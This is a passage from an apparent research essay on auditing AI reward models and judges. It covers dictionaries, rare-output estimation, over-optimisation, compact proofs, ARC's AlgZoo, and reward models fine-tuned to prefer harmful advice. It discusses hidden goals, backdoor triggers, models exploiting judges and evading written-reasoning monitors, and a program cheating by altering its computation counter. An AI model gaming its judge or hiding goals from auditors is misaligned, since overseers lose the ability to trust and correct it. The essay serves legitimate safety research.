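An auditor of a text judge must rely on explanations instead of proofs. A narrower range of inputs helps here too, because general sparse autoencoders have large gaps. For example, Anthropic found that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but a 34-million-feature dictionary for that model had features for only about 60% of them.

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, argue that a general dictionary uses its limited number of features for patterns common everywhere. They trained dictionaries on activations from one layer in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, using only medical text (about 195,000 questions with answers). They compared these with Gemma Scope, a set of general dictionaries for the same models.

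The medical dictionaries explained about 15 to 20% more of the variance in the activations. They included features for infectious mononucleosis, loss of taste and fractures of the femur. On the same subject, the general dictionaries had features for words such as "often", "overall" and "a".

O'Neill and colleagues also examined the error each dictionary left. If a linear formula can predict part of that error from the activation, the dictionary probably lacks features it could have represented. The medical dictionaries left less error than the general ones, but a larger share of it was nonlinear, so adding more features of the same kind might not remove it.

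A judge that only grades medical answers would allow the same approach, and its auditor could expect better explanations than a general dictionary gives an agent's auditor. The size of the benefit is less certain, because the comparison used the kind of text the medical dictionaries were trained on, which favours them. All the examples had the same layout, and about 94% came from one collection of entrance-exam questions, so some of the improvement may come from format rather than medical content. The share of activation variance a dictionary captures also doesn't measure how much of the judge's scoring it explains, since some of that variance may have no effect on the score.

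A more basic problem is that a dictionary can't learn a feature that its training text never activates. O'Neill and colleagues cite an example from chat models, in which dictionaries trained on general text missed the features for refusing a request, while dictionaries trained on chat data contained them. In the same way, a dictionary fitted to a judge's ordinary inputs could explain those inputs almost perfectly but have no feature for a trigger phrase. Narrowing the training text improves the explanation for inputs like that text, but doesn't show how the judge behaves on other inputs.

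### Estimating how often a rare output occurs

An auditor could instead try to estimate how often a scorer does something unwanted, even if it is too rare to appear in a sample. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define this problem for a model M, an input distribution D and a property C that an output either has (1) or lacks (0). The aim is to estimate

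Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], for x drawn from D

without relying on random samples alone. For a reward model, C could be "the score is above 5". If this happens for one input in ten million, a random sample of 65,536 inputs has a 99% chance of containing no example.

They tested several methods for estimating how often a language model would predict a particular token. The models had one, two or four layers, and the inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as random hexadecimal strings or English words drawn independently according to their frequency. The researchers found the true probabilities, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, by running each model on 4.3 billion inputs per distribution. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

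One approach is importance sampling, in which the auditor draws inputs from an altered distribution that makes the unwanted output common, then corrects for the alteration. Suppose a model gives the unwanted output whenever a certain word appears, and the word appears in one input in a million. The auditor draws inputs so that the word appears in half of them. Each input that triggers the output is weighted by its real probability divided by its altered probability, or 0.000001 / 0.5 = 0.000002. Half of the inputs get this weight and the rest count as zero, so the average is the true rate of one in a million. The correction requires the real probability of each input, so the auditor needs a formula for the input distribution, not just examples.

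The other approach extrapolates from activations. The better of two such methods collects the final activations for ordinary inputs, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many would produce the target token. It works without finding an input that triggers the event, but it assumes that the two parts vary independently. In the experiments, it beat random sampling but was less accurate than importance sampling.

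Both approaches have trouble with the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu (2026) tested them on the same models in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Importance sampling often found no triggering input and gave an estimate of zero, while the activation method gave estimates that were too high. Their own method moves towards the event in stages, much as a one-in-a-billion chance can be estimated as nine successive one-in-ten chances. Its estimates were less biased, but their accuracy varied more from token to token. Some were far too low because the real activations didn't match the distribution the method assumed. In a safety audit, underestimating a danger is usually worse than overestimating it, and when Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily, the older activation method did better than theirs.

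These methods suit a reward model better than an agent. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that they studied only single-token outputs, while an agent's dangerous behaviour would probably involve long texts or sequences of actions. A reward model avoids this limitation because it returns one number after one pass. Its input distribution is also easier to write down. Wu and Hilton suggest using the output of a generative model as the distribution, and the answers a reward model scores already come from one. For any prompt, an auditor with access to that generative model can calculate the exact probability of an answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This calculation doesn't cover the prompts, which come from elsewhere, but there is no comparable formula for the web pages, files and replies that an agent receives.

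Wu and Hilton also suggest a way to detect deceptive alignment. The auditor would write down a distribution that gives every possible real input some probability, then estimate how often the model does something catastrophic. To avoid false positives, the auditor has to define "catastrophic" so strictly that the model could never do it by accident. That is difficult for a judge, because its typical failure is overrating a bad answer, and an honest judge regularly does this by mistake.

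ARC has since developed estimates that need no samples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts from a formula for the input distribution and calculates how each layer changes its averages, correlations and more detailed statistics. Using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples, the method estimated the probability of events as rare as one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. However, the networks had random weights and the inputs followed a bell curve. Trained networks and real-world inputs are still open problems.

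In an overview of ARC's work, one of its researchers points out that an auditor can't calculate from a model's weights how often people ask for help with homework, and so has to learn the input distribution from examples. The researcher considers this safe because a trained model may have been optimised to fool people, while the processes that generate real-world data have not. That reasoning doesn't hold for a judge used in training, because its inputs come from a model that is being optimised to get high scores from that judge.

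### Inputs from a model in training

An audit done before training can quickly become outdated. Suppose an auditor studies 10,000 answers from the starting model, and the judge overrates a certain kind of answer that makes up one in 100,000. The auditor has a 90% chance of seeing none of these answers. If the judge scores them 0.5 points too high and the penalty strength λ is 0.05, the idealised formula for training multiplies their odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. They then make up about 18% of all answers. Real training can reinforce only the answers the model produces during training, so it may miss a flaw this rare. But it produces far more answers than most auditors examine, and it can reach unusual ones through a series of small changes.

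In 2022, researchers at OpenAI measured how such drift leads to over-optimisation. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights instead. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels, then optimised a language model against these smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

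The researchers described the large model's score as a function of d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the optimised model's answers have moved from those of the starting model:

choosing the best of n answers: score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: score = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.2 in the first formula, quality peaks at d = 2.5 and returns to its starting level at d = 5. Larger reward models allowed more improvement before the decline. An auditor who studies only the starting model's answers examines the judge only at d = 0 and sees neither the improvement nor the decline.

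Current reward models still overrate unusual inputs, as Christian and colleagues found in 2025 when they searched for high-scoring text. Better engineering alone may not prevent this. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical judge made of several strong models that carefully investigate another model's outputs for signs of catastrophe. It argues that a smarter model could find catastrophic outputs that even a well-built judge of this kind would rate as safe.

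The drift also gives the auditor evidence of the judge's flaws, because training in effect searches for answers that the judge overrates and makes them more common. If the judge favours one company's products, those products may start to appear in answers where they don't belong. But this evidence arrives only after the flaw has affected the model, and it excludes the subliminal effects described earlier, which aren't visible in the text.

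### How results change with the choice of inputs

Even without any training, an audit's result can depend heavily on which inputs the auditor chooses. ArmoRM, the reward model with 19 scores, should be easier to audit than most because each score is labelled with what it is meant to measure. A researcher tested whether each score predicted which of two answers people had preferred. To pass, a score had to rank the preferred answer higher in at least 65% of pairs, by a statistically reliable margin.

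Only one of the 19 scores, readability, passed on 800 pairs from an Anthropic dataset. Seventeen passed on RewardBench, and all but readability passed on pairs from HelpSteer2, a dataset from Nvidia. Anthropic's raters had sometimes chosen the more helpful answer and sometimes the less harmful one, and the answers differed in many ways. The researcher therefore also selected pairs from HelpSteer2 whose answers differed mainly in one property.

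| Score | Agreement with raters on Anthropic's pairs | Agreement on pairs that differ mainly in this property |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 43% | 67% |
| Correctness | 45% | 65% |
| Coherence | 47% | 67% |
| Complexity | 38% | 86% |
| Verbosity | 39% | 95% |

The counts of passing scores are hard to interpret. A good measure of verbosity need not predict which answer people prefer, so failing this test doesn't show that a score is wrong. Passing is also weak evidence, since 18 scores that all predict overall preference may all be measuring general quality. On the pairs that differed mainly in helpfulness, the safety score predicted the more helpful answer 71% of the time, more often than the helpfulness score did. The targeted pairs are a better test. They show that the verbosity score does track verbosity, which an auditor with only Anthropic's pairs would probably have missed. The figure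 for complexity, however, comes from only 35 targeted pairs.

Small changes in wording can matter as much as the choice of dataset. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) found that reward models frequently reversed their preferences when someone paraphrased an answer, inserted a pattern or added a backdoor trigger without changing the meaning. It proposes that the models rely on features that usually predict which answer is better but are easily disturbed by rewording.

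This instability makes a judge's effective range of inputs wider than it looks. A judge of medical answers may receive only one subject in one format, but testing it on one wording of an answer doesn't show how it treats other wordings. The instability also makes hidden goals harder to identify, because a goal should persist when the wording changes. An auditor has to average over several paraphrases of each answer to separate a persistent preference from these reversals, which multiplies the number of tests.

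### Ways to keep the inputs fixed

A judge that filters a finished dataset has fixed inputs, so an auditor can check its score for every text. When a judge is used to train a model or monitor agents, its inputs keep changing, and every way of limiting that change has drawbacks.

The strictest option is to replace free text with a template. A form with ten yes-or-no fields, for example, would give the judge only 1,024 possible inputs, and an auditor could check them all. ACAS Xu can work with five numbers because sensors supply them. For a written answer, another model would have to fill in the form, and that model's inputs would be as varied as the original judge's. The form would also omit anything its fields don't cover. A looser template could fix only the instructions and layout, but a model in training would still control the answer.

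Developers could also filter out answers that are too long, in the wrong language or otherwise unlike those in the audit. This would exclude some good but unfamiliar answers, which training is meant to encourage. A model in training can also learn to write answers that pass the filter and still exploit the judge. The usual penalty for departing from the starting model has a similar purpose, but it reduces the improvement from training. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, a stronger penalty also increased the transfer of hidden traits.

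A separate model could reword every answer before the judge reads it, which would remove some triggers. But rewording can reverse a reward model's preferences, so this step would also introduce new errors, and the judge could no longer assess the original style.

An out-of-range alarm lets every input through but warns the developer when one differs from those in the audit. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* offers some support for this idea. Sparse autoencoder features clearly separated ordinary inputs from altered ones, although the difference was almost invisible in the raw activations. A dictionary fitted to the judge's normal inputs might also detect unfamiliar ones, since it should rebuild their activations less accurately. However, the evidence covers only three known kinds of alteration, and a model in training could drift in ways that don't set off the alarm. False alarms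 also create work or waste data. If an alarm wrongly flags 1% of a million answers, somebody has to review 10,000 of them or discard them unread.

A better alarm would be triggered by an unusual cause for a score, rather than by an unusual input. It would flag an ordinary-looking answer that scored well for a different reason than usual, and ignore a new kind of answer that scored well for the usual reasons. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. According to the researcher's overview, nobody has yet turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, and the work is mostly on hold.

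The remaining option is to repeat the audit during training as the inputs change. Developers can save every answer with its score, so the auditor can sample exactly what the judge has received since the last audit. Interpretability analysis takes longer to repeat than simple behavioural tests, but much of the computation can run in parallel. Patching all of Nadaf's pairs ten times would take about twenty weeks on one graphics processor, or one day on 140. People or other models would still have to interpret the results each time, and new kinds of answers might require a new dictionary. If an audit finds a flaw, the model being trained has already learned from the scores given since the previous audit, so the developer has to return to an earlier version and repeat that part of the training.

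## Whether grading is a smaller task than acting

Premise 4 claims that a scorer's job is small, which would make repeated audits take less work. The premise draws on an old idea in machine learning that an objective is usually simpler than the behaviour that achieves it.

### Objectives and policies

In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to each event, and a policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. Normally a designer writes the reward function and training produces the policy. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers, from observed behaviour, a reward function for which that behaviour would be optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for this in 2000, and noted that reinforcement learning as a field rests on the assumption that a reward function is the most succinct and transferable definition of a task. In chess, for example,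 a few lines of code can recognise checkmate, but playing well takes a large program or years of study.

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) applied the idea to auditing. It borrows the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can predict that the trip will end at the airport without being able to predict any of the turns. Michaud and colleagues expect the complexity of human objectives to stay constant or grow slowly, while agents grow more complex quickly as they improve. The advantage of auditing the reward function instead of the policy would therefore grow. They still expect human objectives to be too complicated to describe by hand.

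This argument is about objectives, but an auditor has to examine a network that recognises whether an outcome meets the objective. "Arrive at the airport" is a short description only for someone who already knows what an airport looks like. A network that scored photographs of the trip would have to tell a terminal from a shopping centre, and might use most of its weights to do so.

The difficulty of grading also depends on when the scoring model gives its score. If it scores a car trip to the airport at the end, it only has to recognise the airport. If it scores each turn as the car makes it, it needs the same map as the driver to tell whether the turn leads towards the airport. Reinforcement learning calls this second kind of scoring a value function, which estimates future reward from the current situation. A reward model that scores a plan, or the first half of a solution, acts as a value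 function, so a simple objective does not by itself make the model much simpler than a good planner.

### A reward function that learned the wrong rule

Michaud and colleagues also examined some learned reward functions directly. In the simplest case, an agent moves around a grid, shown as a greyscale image of 11 by 11 pixels. A goal block is placed at random in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The true reward is 1 when the agent covers the goal and 0 otherwise. A network learned to predict this reward from the images before and after each move. It learned from the true rewards, so its training data contained none of the mistakes that human raters make.

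In this world, the network's output closely matched the true reward. Computing the true reward requires both images, because the first shows where the goal is and the second shows whether the agent covers it. But when the researchers measured how strongly each pixel affected the output, they found that the network relied mainly on the second image. They guessed that it had learned to output 0 if a goal was visible and 1 otherwise. This rule matches the true one in this world because the goal disappears only when the agent is standing on it. To test their guess, the researchers made images that the world would never produce.

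| Hand-made input | True reward | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Two goals, with the agent on one | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goals, with the agent on one | 1 | A negative number |

The result partly supports the idea that reward functions are easier to audit. The learned rule fits in one sentence, and a few images were enough to confirm it. Watching an agent would have revealed much less. In a second world, with goals in both corners, the network scored reaching a goal at about 0 and everything else slightly below 0. Agents trained on these scores did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal still scored higher than not reaching one. The flaw would matter in a world containing an object that removes all the goals, because an agent trained on the learned reward would go straight to it.

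But the result counts against the second half of the premise, that the auditor knows what computation to expect. The task was very narrow, and the network still learned something that surprised the researchers. The same happened with two Atari games, where the networks had to predict when the player scored. The Breakout network relied mostly on the position of the ball, while the Seaquest network relied mostly on the score display, and its predictions became much noisier when the researchers removed the display. The networks differed because Seaquest updates its display at the moment of the reward, but Breakout updates it one step later, too late to be useful. A text judge could take a similar shortcut by rewarding answers that include a claim to be correct.

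Knowing what a reward function computes also doesn't settle whether it is harmful, because many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. Suppose s is the situation before a move, s′ is the situation after it, and γ is the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards. For any function Φ of the situation, adding

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged, because each move's addition cancels part of the next one's. An auditor could find a large, strange term of this form and worry about it for no reason. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best outcomes, in contrast, might barely change the numbers but would completely change what the agent does. Michaud and colleagues conclude that existing tools, which treat all changes in output as equally important, are poorly suited to reward functions. They didn't audit the agents' policies with the same tools, so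 the experiment doesn't measure how much easier a reward function is to understand than a policy.

### Short descriptions of what raters prefer

Short descriptions capture a good part of people's preferences between chatbot answers, even though those preferences are messy. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) looked for the properties behind raters' choices in seven preference datasets. They converted each answer into a vector with a standard text-embedding model, subtracted one answer's vector from the other's, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. Each dataset's autoencoder had only 32 features, about four of which were active on a typical pair. One language model described each feature in words, and another tested the description on 300 new pairs. A simple regression then predicted the raters' choices from the features.

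The team measured the predictions on a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction. The features averaged 0.672, while a reward model with 3 billion weights, used as an estimate of the best achievable result, averaged 0.766. A few describable features therefore achieved about two thirds of the reward model's gain over guessing. An earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that 5 to 10 concepts accounted for much of the signal that embeddings could predict.

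Many of the features concern style or manner. On Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots, headings and lists raised an answer's win rate by 19 percentage points, and refusing a request lowered it by 31. Movva and colleagues found that including the prompt in the vectors didn't improve the predictions, possibly because the answers already imply what matters in the prompt. Much of this grading is therefore simple in the sense the premise requires. But the rules differ between datasets, so an auditor can't know them before examining the data. For example, flippant jokes helped on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt in one of Anthropic's datasets.

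The remaining third is harder to interpret. Larger dictionaries produced more redundant features and hardly improved the predictions, so the missing part may not consist of more features of the same kind. The study also excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, where grading is most likely to require expertise. And it explains only the raters' choices. A reward model trained on those choices could reach the same judgments in another way, as the network in the grid world did.

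OpenAI researchers Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) started from the reward model instead. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* describes ARGO, a method that searches for a written rubric that reproduces a reward model's choices. A language model proposes rubrics. A separate judge uses each rubric to compare pairs of answers, and the rubric scores higher the more closely the judge's preferences match the reward model's. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring kinds of rubric more likely, and the next round's instructions include feedback on what worked.

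The rubrics agreed with a reward model trained on ordinary users' preferences on about 76% of new pairs, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers trained the rubrics on the users' own labels instead, agreement was only about 64%, probably because the reward model smooths out noise in those labels. One of the best rubrics gave high weight to concrete results "even if minor inaccuracies" were present, and included a preference for accepting the user's premise and answering confidently. A developer could act on this finding, because a model trained on such scores might learn to make things up.

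The rubric and the reward model disagree on the remaining 24% or so of pairs. Some of these may be near-ties that don't matter, but there are easily enough disagreements to conceal a hidden goal. Suppose a reward model favours one company's products, and this changes its choice on one pair in a hundred. Adding that rule to the rubric would raise agreement by at most one percentage point, so a search for the best overall rubric could easily miss it. An auditor would have to search specifically among the pairs on which the two disagree.

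A short rubric also doesn't show that the computation needed to apply it is small. The criterion "factually correct" is two words long, but applying it requires knowledge of the facts. ARGO's rubrics can be short because the judge that applies them is a general reasoning model, which supplies nearly all of the ability to recognise the objective they describe.

### When checking is as hard as producing

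How much knowledge grading requires depends on the task. A mathematical proof written in a formal language is easy to check, even though finding it may take years. A fairly small program can confirm that each step follows from earlier ones, and this doesn't require understanding why the proof works. People can read the whole program, and it has no learned weights that could encode a hidden goal.

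A change to the software of a large payment system is hard to check. The reviewer wants to know that no sequence of requests would let a customer spend the same money twice, and passing a set of tests can't establish that. The reviewer has to understand which conditions the rest of the system relies on and how the new code could break them, which is the same knowledge the author needed to write the change safely. If the author may have hidden a flaw on purpose, the reviewer may need to know more than the author. Rating a long plan raises the same problem, because the rater has to predict what would happen if somebody carried it out.

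Developers mostly need learned judges for tasks that are hard to grade, because if a short program can check the answer, they can use the program. Michaud and colleagues make the related point that reward learning is useful precisely when nobody can specify the true reward by hand. Tasks that are clearly easy to grade are therefore poor evidence about the judges that most need an audit.

The gap between objectives and agents is predicted to widen, but this is also less certain for judges. The objective "contains no security flaws" stays the same as programmers improve, but recognising a violation gets harder as the flaws become more subtle. A judge that has to keep up with better agents will need more knowledge each year, even if its rubric never changes.

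A judge does have one lasting advantage, which is that it starts from a finished attempt. Confirming a fault in that attempt can be much quicker than finding it. For example, in a contest run by ARC, contestants write programs that estimate the average output of a random neural network within a limit on computation. Measuring an estimate's error is simple arithmetic, but a program could cheat by altering the counter that records how much computation it has used. ARC warns that such tricks are possible and would be unmistakable once pointed out. A scorer given only the error and the counter would miss them, because finding them requires understanding the program.

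### Judges that reason and use tools

Developers can make a judge more capable by letting it write out its reasoning before it decides. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers and runs through all of them for each token it writes. Each pass can build on the text from earlier ones, so if the model writes 1,000 tokens first, a chain of reasoning can run through as many as 80,000 layers. The judge can then check an answer against one criterion at a time, work through a calculation and return to a point it had flagged as uncertain.

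ARGO offers some evidence that looser rubrics improve a judge's agreement with a reward model. For a reward model trained on expert preferences, early rubrics contained many explicit rules, such as a cap of 3 on the overall score of any answer with invented references. Later rubrics dropped most of these rules and left the judge to combine the criteria, and agreement with the reward model on new pairs improved. The explicit rules had been easy to misapply, but they were also the part of the procedure that an auditor could have checked by reading.

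Sodhi and colleagues describe another case in which a judge would need tools. They studied a reward model that compares web pages, trained on human raters' judgements of how pages look. It rated a page with a better layout but broken buttons above the other page. A picture wouldn't reliably reveal the fault, because a broken button can look exactly like a working one. A judge with a browser could detect it by clicking the buttons.

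Each of these additions weakens the argument for auditing judges. A reward model's score is one dot product, which the auditor can split exactly into its parts. A reasoning judge's verdict depends on the text it has written, so after tracing the verdict to that text, the auditor still has to explain why the judge wrote it. The judge may also choose its words partly at random, so the same answer can get different verdicts. The auditor can read the written reasoning, but the AI Security Institute's tests showed that models can do much of their thinking without writing it down.

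Giving a judge tools removes most of the remaining limits on its task. A judge with a browser chooses which pages to open, and those pages may contain text designed to influence it. If it can save files, it can carry information from one case to the next. Premises 1 and 3 don't hold for a judge with these tools.

Developers can sometimes get the benefit of a tool without giving it to the judge. A fixed program could click every button on a page and pass the list of failures to a narrow scorer. Sodhi and colleagues similarly recommend a second reward model or test that focuses on whether the page works. Each part is then simple enough to examine separately, but the checks only cover faults that somebody thought to test for, so a judge with tools is most useful when nobody knows in advance where the fault will be.

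### Proofs about a network that finds the largest number

Even if a judge's task is small, an auditor may not be able to understand the whole network that performs it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed a way to measure such understanding in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They reasoned that someone who understands a network should be able to prove that it works without trying every input, so they measured the length of the proof and the accuracy it guarantees.

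Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with about 8,300 parameters, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs. All 151 used essentially the same method. A transformer's attention block sets how much weight each item in the input gets, and these networks gave each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one lower. If the input contains 40 and 37, for instance, 40 gets about 41 times the weight of 37. The network then copies the number with the most weight to its output.

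This explanation was difficult to turn into a proof, even though it sounds complete. The shorter proofs relied on simplifying assumptions and had to account for the worst possible effect of whatever they left out. The table shows four of the 102 proof strategies.

| Proof strategy | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Reduce each input to cases with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
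| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same without one algebraic refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second strategy uses some understanding of the network to reduce the work of checking it. Because of how attention averages its inputs, the network must be right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler ones, which contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other number from the original. Checking these takes about four million times less work than running every input, and the guaranteed accuracy falls by less than five percentage points.

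Using the whole explanation made the proof shorter but the guarantee much weaker. The explanation is only approximately true, and the small deviations from it, which Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, have no pattern that a proof could use. In practice they largely cancel out, but a proof that can't show how they combine has to allow for all of them pushing towards the wrong answer. When the researchers simplified each of four matrices separately, this worst case became so bad that the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

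Even the 95.3% guarantee would be weak protection against a hidden goal. It leaves nearly 800,000 inputs on which the network might do anything, and any one of them could trigger a backdoor. A proof about a judge would also need a formal definition of correct performance, and "the better answer" is harder to define than "the largest number".

### Later work on compact proofs

Researchers have since extended the approach to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studied networks that learn to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as the rotations of a solid. Other researchers had already published explanations of these networks. The team converted both those explanations and its own into proofs. Its own gave tighter guarantees with shorter proofs, and the team argues that the earlier explanations were incomplete. So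 even specialists studying a precisely defined task can accept an incomplete explanation until they try to prove something with it. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extended compact explanations to an MLP block, which the 2024 transformers lacked, by showing that the block approximately computes an integral.

People had to construct these proofs by hand for each network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to automate the work with a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of features for many layers at once. The proof follows the crosscoder's reconstruction error through the network. If K is the largest factor by which a layer can magnify a difference between two inputs, then

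error after the layer ≤ K × error before the layer + new error from the layer.

Suppose K is 10 and each layer adds an error of 0.01. The upper bound on the total error is 0.01 after one layer, 0.11 after two, 1.11 after three and 11.11 after four, although the actual error may stay tiny. This is why the method gives useful guarantees for single MLP blocks but not for a whole language model, even one with 33 million weights that writes children's stories.

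Much of the new error comes from features that interact inside a neuron. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature at a neuron accounts for about 30% of that neuron's total feature input. The team raised this share to 60% by penalising interactions in training, with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. It also reports early evidence that strong interactions may help identify models with planted backdoors, which would make the measure useful to an auditor even without a complete proof.

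*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tests whether features describe a language model faithfully, using the kind of software that verified the aircraft networks. Ladner and Althoff calculated a limit on how far a sparse autoencoder could depart from the model's real activations when words in a sentence were replaced with synonyms in any combination. Retraining the autoencoder to lower this limit reduced the limit by about 90% in one layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Yet the software could prove for only two or three of the 20 most active features that they would stay in the top 20 under every replacement. Part of the problem is GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction for 21% of sentences when a single word was replaced by a synonym. The software can't yet handle the whole model, so these guarantees cover one layer at a time.

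### A network with 432 weights

ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is the most direct evidence on whether a bounded task makes a network fully understandable. It is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, each of which performs a simple task. ARC has spent the most time on networks that take a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

ARC treats an explanation as an estimate of a network's accuracy deduced from its weights, without running the network on examples. To decide whether the explanation is complete, ARC counts surprise in bits. Each yes-or-no fact about the weights that could equally have gone the other way adds one bit, and any surprise left about the accuracy once the explanation is known adds to the total. Training selects the weights from many possibilities, and this selection can also be measured in bits. ARC considers the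 network fully understood if the total surprise is no larger than the amount of selection.

The smallest example has 10 weights and compares two numbers. Its output follows a different linear formula in each of several regions of its input, and ARC checked the regions one by one. The signs and sizes of the weights added 14 bits of surprise, and comparing the coefficients in four regions added 4 bits. In each of two more regions, the network works only because two coefficients agree to within about one part in 2,000, and these two matches added 22 bits. The total is 40 bits, plausibly about as much as training needed to select these weights. The explanation also predicts an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

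| Weights | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | State of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Wrong about once in 13,000 | Complete |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less complete |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial |

Checking every region isn't feasible for the network with 432 weights, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. ARC looked for features instead. One of the network's 16 neurons computes the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent. Others compute the largest number with one position left out, which helps because leaving out the largest number makes the maximum fall. ARC used this idea to hand-build a network that is right 99% of the time. But ARC could explain only five of the trained network's neurons this way. Most of the other 11 have denser connections, and the small errors in each approximation add up.

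These networks satisfy premises 3 and 4 better than any real judge. Their inputs follow a known formula, their task can be stated in one sentence, and the whole network would fit on a page. ARC's standard is stricter than an audit requires, because an auditor who wants to rule out a hidden goal doesn't need to account for every correct answer. Still, if a bounded task were enough for complete coverage, it should be achievable for a network with 432 weights. A reward model with 8 billion weights has almost 20 million times as many.

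Progress since January has been mainly on untrained networks. On wide networks with random weights, the sample-free method of Wu and colleagues was in some tests more than 100 times as efficient as sampling. ARC acknowledges that the method breaks down as networks get deeper, and that trained networks are still challenging "even for tiny models". ARC plans to solve the problem for random weights first and then adapt the solution to each step of training. It encourages contestants to use language models, which are rapidly getting better at such problems. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk at the end of August, Hilton (2026) still described the small trained networks as remarkably challenging to interpret fully.

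The 11 unexplained neurons are also a reason not to treat unexpected computation as suspect. They probably help to find the second-largest number in a way that nobody has yet worked out, and there is no reason to think they serve a hidden goal. If most of the neurons in a harmless network of this size are hard to explain, a reward model will contain a vast amount of computation that looks equally strange, and an auditor won't be able to decide which part to investigate from strangeness alone.

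## What a judge keeps from the assistant it was built from

Much of the computation that makes a reward model hard to explain was already in the assistant before it was trained to grade. The finished model returns only a number, but its network may still contain most of what the assistant had learned. The main objection to the argument that scoring models are easier to audit is that limiting a model's output to a number doesn't simplify its network.

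A judge can inherit representations, values and dispositions to act, which matter to an auditor for different reasons. Representations are internal features that stand for properties of a text, such as its language or the medical risk it describes. Any competent judge needs them, but they could also serve a hidden goal. Values are tendencies to rate some things above others, and they can skew scores on ordinary inputs. Dispositions to act are tendencies that depend on the situation, such as leniency towards a model that would be shut down if it scored badly. A disposition may not affect any score until an input describes the situation that triggers it.

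### Knowledge that a judge reuses

Preference pairs can teach a model what raters like, but there are far too few of them to teach medicine, law or programming, so that knowledge has to come from the base model. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that base models' results on many standard benchmarks correlate at 0.8 or more with the quality of the reward models built on them. Replacing the usual choice, Llama 3, with the best base model of similar size improved results by 3 to 14%. Half of the top 30 entries on the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024 were still built on Llama 3 models. A flaw in one popular base model could therefore affect many judges, but auditing that base model would also help with auditing all of them.

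A reward model seems to use the same representations for many subjects, so a small change can have wide effects. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) further trained two reward models with about 8 billion weights, one based on Llama and one on Qwen. They gave each model 1,000 preference pairs on a single subject, either medicine or finance, and labelled the harmful answer as the better one in every pair. In one pair, about a two-year-old who had just had a first seizure during a fever, the harmful answer said there was usually no need to rush to the emergency department, while the sound one told the parents to have her seen that day.

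The researchers then tested the reward models on 799 new pairs covering eight subjects. A different language model had written these pairs, so the reward models couldn't simply recognise the style of the harmful answers from training.

Before the extra training, the Llama-based reward model never preferred the harmful answer. After training on 1,000 medical pairs, it preferred the harmful answer in 86% of the pairs on the seven other subjects, which included law, home repairs and computer security. After training on 1,000 financial pairs, the figure was 97%. As a control, the researchers trained the same model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the more polite one counted as better. This version preferred the harmful answer in 9.5% of the test pairs.

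Training could change the reward direction w, but turned it by less than half a degree. The final activations changed instead. Leaving aside any constant, a score is the length of w times the length of the final activation times the cosine of the angle between them, so for given lengths, a smaller angle gives a higher score.

| Version of the Llama-based reward model | Advice closer to w on average | Average gap in score |
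|---|---|---|
| Original | Sound, by 14.9° | 37.1 in favour of sound advice |
| Trained to prefer politeness | Sound, by 1.2° | 3.0 in favour of sound advice |
| Trained on harmful medical or financial advice | Harmful, by 1.1° to 1.4° | 2.6 to 3.6 in favour of harmful advice |

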